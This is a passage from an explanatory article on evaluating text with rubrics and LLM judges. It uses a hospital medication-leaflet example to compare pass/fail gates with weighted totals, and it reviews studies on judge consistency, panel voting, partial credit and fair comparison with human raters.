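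The human grades were also too inconsistent for a regression to recover a stable set of priorities from them. Kappa between the annotators was 0.296 for articles and 0.162 for blog posts. The intraclass correlations were negative, which can happen when raters differ more about the same text than the texts differ from one another.

Even with reliable grades, a regression is a risky way to handle hard constraints. If every leaflet in the training data contains the urgent-help instruction, the regression cannot estimate how much omitting it should lower the score. If only a few leaflets lack it, the estimate will be very uncertain. The pharmacists don't need data to know how serious the omission is, so they can set the rule for H3 themselves and use a regression only to weigh organisation, clarity and tone.

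### The price of a gate

Under a gate, one mistaken No is enough to reject a good leaflet. If each check wrongly fails a good text with probability e, and the errors are independent, a flawless text passes n checks with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly returning No, a flawless leaflet passes four checks 81% of the time and ten checks 60% of the time. These errors lower the average score much less under a weighted sum than under a gate, which gives a score of 0 for any No. If four checks carry half the weight, each mistaken No lowers the leaflet's score by 0.125, so its average is 0.975, compared with 0.81 under the gate.

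A 5% error rate may be optimistic for checks that need judgement, since physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases. For 95% of flawless texts to pass all ten checks, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of them.

However, errors may cluster in the same texts, in which case fewer good texts fail than if errors were independent. Yu and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this. They trained a language model to score the criteria and compared its verdicts with those of several stronger models. It matched them on 95.0% of the criteria, and on every criterion for 87.3% of the responses. With an average of 3.15 criteria per response, independent errors would give full agreement on about 85% of responses. Before training, the model matched them on 71.7% of the criteria, and on every criterion for 51.9% of the responses, compared with the 35% that independent errors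 would give. These figures include mistaken passes as well as mistaken failures, so they show that errors accumulate but not how many good responses a gate would reject.

If two independent raters must both say No before a leaflet fails a check, a 5% rate of wrong failures falls to 0.25%, and a flawless text passes ten checks 98% of the time. But this rule also lets more faulty leaflets through. If each rater wrongly passes 5% of them, nearly 10% will pass the check. For H3, raters who disagree should look for the passage instead of letting the leaflet pass.

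Gates also discard the differences between failing texts. B gets zero, just as a blank page would, although it needs only one more sentence to pass. KWBench likewise gives zero to responses that fail its gate, although those responses still met about half of the other criteria.

This loss matters most when few texts pass. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their partial scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, enough to show that Gemini 3.8 Flash was ahead of the other three. On the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, the main systems tested had pass rates of 0% or 2.6%, while their average scores ranged from 0 to 12.8%.

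In training, a gate can remove the learning signal completely. Yu and colleagues' method rewards a response for scoring higher than other responses to the same prompt. If the gate sets all their scores to zero, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### What a total can hide

A weighted sum doesn't discard information in this way, but it is easy to misread. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compares six essays by Korean school students with 24 by four language models. Three university students of Korean language and literature scored all 30 on 16 criteria worth a total of 100 points. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the school students' 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points.

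Two formal criteria, spelling and a suitable level of formality, accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. The models' essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for formality in 70 of them. The students scored higher than the models' combined average on three other qualities.

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 |
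| Formality | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 |
| Creative expression | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 |

Removing spelling and formality from the total would shrink the gap but not eliminate it. On the remaining 85 points, the models' essays would average 67% and the students' 55%. The models also stayed ahead when the researchers gave all 16 criteria equal weight. So the weights alone don't explain the models' lead, but the total doesn't show that the students were ahead on creativity.

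The readers seemed to agree well on the total, where the intraclass correlation for their average score was 0.821. It was only 0.405 for creative content, 0.361 for creative expression and 0.231 for natural phrasing. For natural phrasing, one reader gave every model a higher average than the students, while another gave every model a lower one.

The total could still look reliable because the disputed criteria had little effect on it. Natural phrasing was worth only five points, and at least 80% of the ratings for each kind of creativity were zero. Agreement on the total therefore doesn't show that raters agreed on its parts.

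The study is too small to settle which essays were better. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models. They guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it, and those guesses may have influenced their ratings.

### One total or a verdict with a profile

Instead of a total, the pharmacists can report a pass verdict and list the ratings beside it.

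| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Required checks | Pass | Fail: no instruction on urgent help |
| Organisation | 3 | 5 |
| Clarity | 3 | 5 |
| Tone | 3 | 5 |

The table shows that B isn't ready to print and that adding one sentence would probably make it the better leaflet. Readers couldn't tell from a score of 0.875 that B has this fault, or from a score of zero that the fault is easy to fix. With a separate verdict, the pharmacists also don't have to decide how many points of clarity an urgent-help instruction is worth.

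A profile doesn't always show which leaflet is best. If two leaflets pass every check and one is better organised while the other is clearer, the pharmacists need weights or an order of priority to choose between them. Training a model also usually requires a single number. In either case, they can calculate a total from the ratings of the leaflets that pass, publish the formula and keep the separate scores.

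The same approach works for comparing models. Suppose one model's leaflets pass the checks 95% of the time and average 3.2 for clarity, while another's pass 70% of the time and average 4.4. A hospital that reviews every draft might prefer the second model, because its reviewers can throw away the failures. A website that publishes leaflets without review should choose the first, or neither if a 5% failure rate is too high.

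It should also be clear what each average is calculated from. Maloo reports that models scored similarly once they passed KWBench's gate, with averages from 71.7% to 84.1% for the top 12. But every passing response starts with 40 points, and the models' averages on the other 60 ranged more widely, from about 53% to 74%. Each average also covers only the tasks that the model passed, from 24 for one model to 61 for another, so a model that passes only easy tasks may look better than it is. To compare two models' clarity fairly, the pharmacists should average each model's ratings over all its leaflets, or over only the topics where both models passed.

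## Whether language models apply the same rubric consistently

A hospital with thousands of leaflets to score would probably use an LLM judge for most of them. None of the rules for combining scores can correct for a judge that scores the same leaflet differently each time or makes the same mistake every time.

### How a judge runs a mixed rubric

Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's software for mixed rubrics, sends the judge a separate request for each criterion. If programs check H1, H2 and H4, the judge scores the other five criteria (H3a, H3b and the three ratings). That takes five calls per leaflet for one judge and 15 for a panel of three. Separate calls should stop a judge's assessment of tone from affecting its score for organisation, although in the experiments on halo effects they helped some judges more than others.

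The judge answers a Yes/No check with "met", "unmet" or "cannot tell". For a graded rating, it picks from a numbered list of descriptions. Judges can favour an option because of its position, so Autorubric shuffles the list and stores each option's value separately. The highest-rated description of organisation might be option 2 for one leaflet and option 5 for the next, but it always scores 1.

The judge also has to explain each answer in a sentence or two and cite the text. Autorubric's standard prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless it reasons beforehand, it gives the verdict before looking for evidence. Van der Kuil and colleagues' prompt put the reasoning and quotations first. That order seems safer for H3b, because finding nothing to quote can then lead the judge to answer No.

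In Autorubric, a setting determines how a "cannot tell" answer affects the score. Suppose a check on the dose carries 10 of a rubric's 40 points, and the leaflet meets every other criterion, but the judge has no product information to compare the dose with. By default, Autorubric drops the check and gives the leaflet 30 out of 30, a score of 1.0, even though the dose has not been checked. It can instead give half credit for the check, for a score of 0.875, or count it as failed, for 0.75.

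Autorubric can combine a panel's verdicts by majority vote, by weighted vote, or by requiring at least one judge or every judge to say Yes. For a hard constraint, requiring every judge to say Yes lets fewer faulty leaflets through but rejects more good ones.

### Running the same judge twice

Girrbach and colleagues' judges often changed their overall scores from one run to the next, but a newer model scoring separate qualities was more consistent. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) tested their company's system for writing social-media posts. They had Qwen3.5-122B-A10B score every post three times, from 1 to 5, on how well it fitted its task and, separately, how well it fitted the brand. The three scores were within a point of each other 99% of the time for task fit and 97% of the time for brand fit. Quadratic-weighted agreement was 0.71 for task fit and 0.78 for brand fit.

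Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the average scores were between 4.1 and 4.3, which left little room for larger differences. The steady scores also didn't match people's. When Zhao and colleagues tested four changes to their system, the judge and the human reviewers agreed on the direction of only one effect. This doesn't show that the judge was wrong, because the two original reviewers had a weighted kappa of zero with each other on both qualities, which made their scores a poor standard.

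Taking a majority vote over several runs can remove random errors, but not errors that a model repeats. Rao and Callison-Burch tried it on 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations. When they ran the same model several times, its verdicts agreed 86% to 98% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash got 60.4% of labels exactly right without voting, and voting raised that by at most 1.1 percentage points. Voting lowered GPT-5.4 nano's share by 2.0 to 4.1 points.

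When Rao and Callison-Burch stopped shuffling the order of the options, accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and by 4.3 for GPT-5.4 nano, but rose by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The order and wording of the criteria can matter too. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with the original rubrics, with the criteria in reverse order, and with the criteria reworded. Results tended to shift more when the judge read the raw rubric for every text than with the paper's own method, which first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. The shifts were smaller when the rubric was short and simple.

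### Changing the judge

Switching to a different model can change scores far more than rerunning the same one. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 Yes/No checks to reports by three AI research systems on 65 questions. The two models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. In three quarters of their 600 disagreements, Gemini passed the report and Claude failed it.

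| System that wrote the reports | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

With a pass mark of 0.70, two of the systems would pass under Gemini and none under Claude. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 15 of the 65 questions. Nobody settled the disputed verdicts, so Gemini may have been too lenient or Claude too strict. An evaluator who switches judges partway through a project should therefore rescore the earlier texts.

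The judges disagreed on 28% of the checks that called for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. Answering Yes or No still required judgement, as it does for human raters.

A panel's accuracy depends on the models in it. On the 80 CHARM-100 conversations, a majority vote of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.1 8B was exactly right 57.1% of the time, less often than Gemini alone. Llama was right only 19.4% of the time, so it in effect added noise to the vote. But the panel's total scores were slightly closer to the reference scores than Gemini's, with a typical error of 0.200 instead of 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1.

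### Checks and ratings in one rubric

CHARM-100 is the most direct test of an LLM judge on a mixed rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash score all 100 conversations on all six criteria and compared its answers with the reference labels. The last column of the table shows how often a judge would be right if it always gave the most common label.

| Criterion | Format | Exactly right | Within one step | Commonest label every time |
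|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Yes/No | 87% | – | 72% |
| Naturalness | Four grades | 58% | 93% | 36% |
| Satisfaction | Four grades | 42% | 85% | 33% |
| Specificity | Four grades, or not applicable | 39.5% | 86.4% | 31% |
| Helpfulness | Four grades | 38% | 85% | 34% |
| Response length | Three categories | 81% | – | 66% |

The specificity figures exclude 19 conversations that the judge, the reference, or both marked as not applicable. The judge used that label for 16 conversations and the reference for nine, and they overlapped on only six.

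Most of Gemini's errors on the graded criteria were ratings that were too high. Of the 34 responses rated "moderately helpful" in the reference, Gemini rated 31 "very helpful". It also rated all 21 "moderately specific" responses "very specific". Its ratings still put the responses in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.79.

The Yes/No check has the highest exact accuracy, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that this doesn't show that Yes/No checks are more reliable in general. The rubric has only one such check, for factual accuracy, so the judge may have done well because of the format or because factual accuracy was easier to judge. The kappas don't show which explanation is right either, because they are weighted for the graded criteria but not for the check.

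We can compare the ratings with the Yes/No check more fairly by using the published counts to merge the two lower grades and the two upper grades of each rating. The judge is then right 75% to 86% of the time, close to its 87% on the check. Unweighted kappa becomes 0.67 for naturalness, 0.54 for helpfulness, 0.53 for satisfaction and 0.46 for specificity, compared with 0.64 for factual accuracy. Much of the difference in exact accuracy therefore comes from the number of possible answers. The merged scores only stand in for Yes/No answers, though, because Gemini might have answered a direct Yes/No question differently.

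High exact accuracy can also hide a dangerous kind of error. Gemini wrongly failed only two of the 72 accurate responses but passed 11 of the 28 inaccurate ones. If the hospital used a judge with that error rate to check doses, about four in ten leaflets with a wrong dose would pass.

A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so the labels are not a perfect standard. When a second annotator labelled 50 of the conversations, the annotator's kappa with the reference labels was 0.62 for factual accuracy, about the same as the judge's. For helpfulness, the second annotator's weighted kappa was 0.78 and the judge's was 0.63, so the judge seems to have had more room for improvement on helpfulness.

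### Two grades or three

Partial credit is a compromise between a Yes/No check and a full scale. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 303 AI-written research reports, using 2,593 human-written criteria. Experts and LLM judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

The researchers measured agreement with the macro F1 score. For each grade,

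F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For each grade, TP counts the times both the expert and the judge gave it, FP the times only the judge did, and FN the times only the expert did. Macro F1 is the average of the grades' F1 scores. The ranges in the table cover reports by the three systems.

| Judge | Two grades | Three grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.717–0.732 | 0.538–0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.718–0.742 | 0.527–0.532 |
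| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.721–0.760 | 0.557–0.567 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones. But they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" in the existing verdicts, which removes every confusion between those two grades from the list of errors. They didn't have anyone judge the reports again with only two grades.

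To see how much this can raise the score, suppose an expert gives each grade to 100 criteria and a judge answers as follows.

| Expert's verdict | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| Partially satisfied | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Not satisfied | 10 | 25 | 65 |

The three F1 scores are 0.66, 0.35 and 0.62, and they average 0.54. Merging the last two grades changes none of the judge's verdicts, but the scores become 0.66 and 0.81, which average 0.74. Both averages are close to the published ones.

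Random guessing also does worse with more grades. If all grades were equally common, it would score 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. Even after allowing for this, the judges did worse with three grades. Their scores were 43% to 52% of the way from guessing to perfect with two grades, but only 29% to 35% with three. The middle grade may be hard to apply, as it is for the invented judge, who recognises only 30 of 100 partial cases. But F1 counts a near miss as a complete error, so it is a poor test of whether the middle grade is useful.

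The systems' total scores are better evidence on whether partial credit helps separate them. Gemini's system scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's 56.6% and 48.7%. The systems ranked in the same order both ways, and partial credit did not widen the gaps between them. With only three systems, that is weak support for the researchers' view. A better test would be to have experts and judges grade the same reports under each format, then measure how closely their totals match.

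The wording of the criteria had clearer effects. Adding short examples raised two-grade F1 by 0.01 to 0.03, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 0.2. Some of that drop may be because the expanded criteria no longer exactly matched what the experts had judged.

### Answers built to pass or fail

When a judge and a human rater disagree, the comparison can't show which one made the error. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing judges on answers whose intended verdict was known in advance. They paired 500 constraints from real conversations with 500 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each wrote two answers to every pair, one meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it. Four judges then gave a Yes/No verdict on each answer.

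| Judge | Right on satisfying answers | Right on violating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |

These judges were much more likely to fail a good answer than to pass a bad one, the reverse of Gemini 3 Flash's pattern on factual accuracy. This is probably because a broken constraint, such as a missing heading, is usually visible in the text, while spotting a false statement takes outside knowledge. If the hospital's judge had the error rates in the first column for both H3a and H3b, and the errors were independent, a flawless leaflet would pass both checks only 72% to 83% of the time.

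The true error rates could be lower, because Canaverde and colleagues inspected only some of the answers by hand, and a judge may have been right to fail an answer that was supposed to satisfy its constraint. They could also be higher, because a deliberate violation is probably easier to spot than a leaflet that names only four of the five warning signs.

The researchers had also removed subjective constraints, such as "Write a creative response", by keeping only constraints on which three judges agreed for at least 70% of tasks. Those three judges were also among the four tested. The results therefore apply to clear constraints that such models already tend to judge alike.

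### Comparing judges with people fairly

Researchers usually test a judge by measuring how well its ratings agree with a pooled label, such as the median of several people's ratings. They then compare that with how well the people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison favours the judge. Pooling averages out some of the individual raters' errors, so the median is easier to agree with than any one person's ratings.

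The data include 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.69 among the six people, so GPT-4 seemed to do better than a person.

He and colleagues instead held out one rater at a time and compared that person's ratings with the median of the other five. The held-out raters' agreement with that median was 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's. They did the same for summaries of code in two programming languages, with three raters each, and for the readability of code, with nine raters.

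| Quality | Held-out human | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
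| Summary fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judges were GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability, which were the best judges in the earlier studies. All three scored below the held-out human, although Mistral Large's shortfall could be due to chance. The newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the original judge in four of the nine rows, and the other two newer models each did so in two.

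The newer models may have been at a disadvantage because He and colleagues reused prompts that the earlier studies had found best for older judges. Alpha is also lower for a judge that ranks texts well but is consistently stricter than people. So the results don't show that newer models are worse at recognising a good summary, but an evaluator can't assume that switching to a newer judge will improve a rubric's scores.

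Combining several agents was no more dependable. SE-Jury combines verdicts from several judging strategies. Using GPT-5.4-mini, it scored 0.46 on readability but −0.04 on how well commit messages explained the reason for a change.

#### Texts on which people disagree

He and colleagues also grouped the texts by how much the human raters agreed. For commit messages, the top group contained those that all six raters scored identically, and the bottom group contained those whose ratings differed by at least two points. In the ratings of reasons for changes, half the messages were in the bottom group. In that group, GPT-4 scored 0.63 and held-out humans scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

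GPT-4-turbo's lead was much larger on disputed summaries. For summary content in Java, its agreement with the pooled label was 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the held-out humans. But the researchers chose these summaries because the raters disagreed about them, which guarantees low agreement among those raters, and they did not use GPT-4-turbo's scores in the selection.

To see how much the selection mattered, they put one of the three human raters in the judge's place and let the other two determine which summaries were disputed. The human "judge" had a lead of 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's apparent superiority therefore doesn't show that it understood difficult summaries better than people did.

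Selection gives human raters an advantage in the top stratum, where they agree perfectly by definition. For commit messages, He and colleagues repeated the comparison with strata based only on the five raters who were not held out. The held-out raters then scored 0.93 on what had changed and 0.76 on why, and GPT-4 still scored significantly lower.

The hospital can make the same comparison if at least four pharmacists rate each leaflet in a trial set. With only three, the median of the remaining two does little to reduce individual error.

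### Fixed checklists and verified quotations

Hong and colleagues try to make judges more consistent with a method called RULERS. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist, which the judge uses unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and supplies evidence. When the evidence is a quotation, a program checks that it appears in the text. Finally, a formula fitted to 200 texts with human scores converts the judge's answers into a score on the human scale, which can correct for a judge that is too strict or too lenient.

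The researchers tested four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters) on four kinds of text. RULERS matched human scores more closely than all four rival methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of judge and text type. On student essays, for example, GPT-4o's quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.44 when it scored the essays directly and 0.71 with RULERS.

The rival methods did not have the 200 human-scored examples, so Hong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini's direct scores the same kind of correction.

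| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, corrected | RULERS without quotations | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Sentences written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The correction alone produced between a third and just over half of the improvement over direct scoring. Most of the rest seems to come from the checklist and how RULERS combines its answers. Removing the quotations lowered agreement on all four kinds of text, but by only 0.02 to 0.05, and the margins of error are large enough that each drop could be due to chance. Using the raw rubric instead of the fixed checklist lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.07, with similar uncertainty.

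Quotations are still useful to the hospital because they make a Yes quick to check. If the judge passes H3b and quotes "contact us", a pharmacist can see at once that the quoted words include no phone number. A program can confirm that the words are in the leaflet, but not that they meet the criterion. A No can't be checked from a quotation, because there is no passage to quote when the instruction is missing, so a pharmacist has to read the whole leaflet to verify it.
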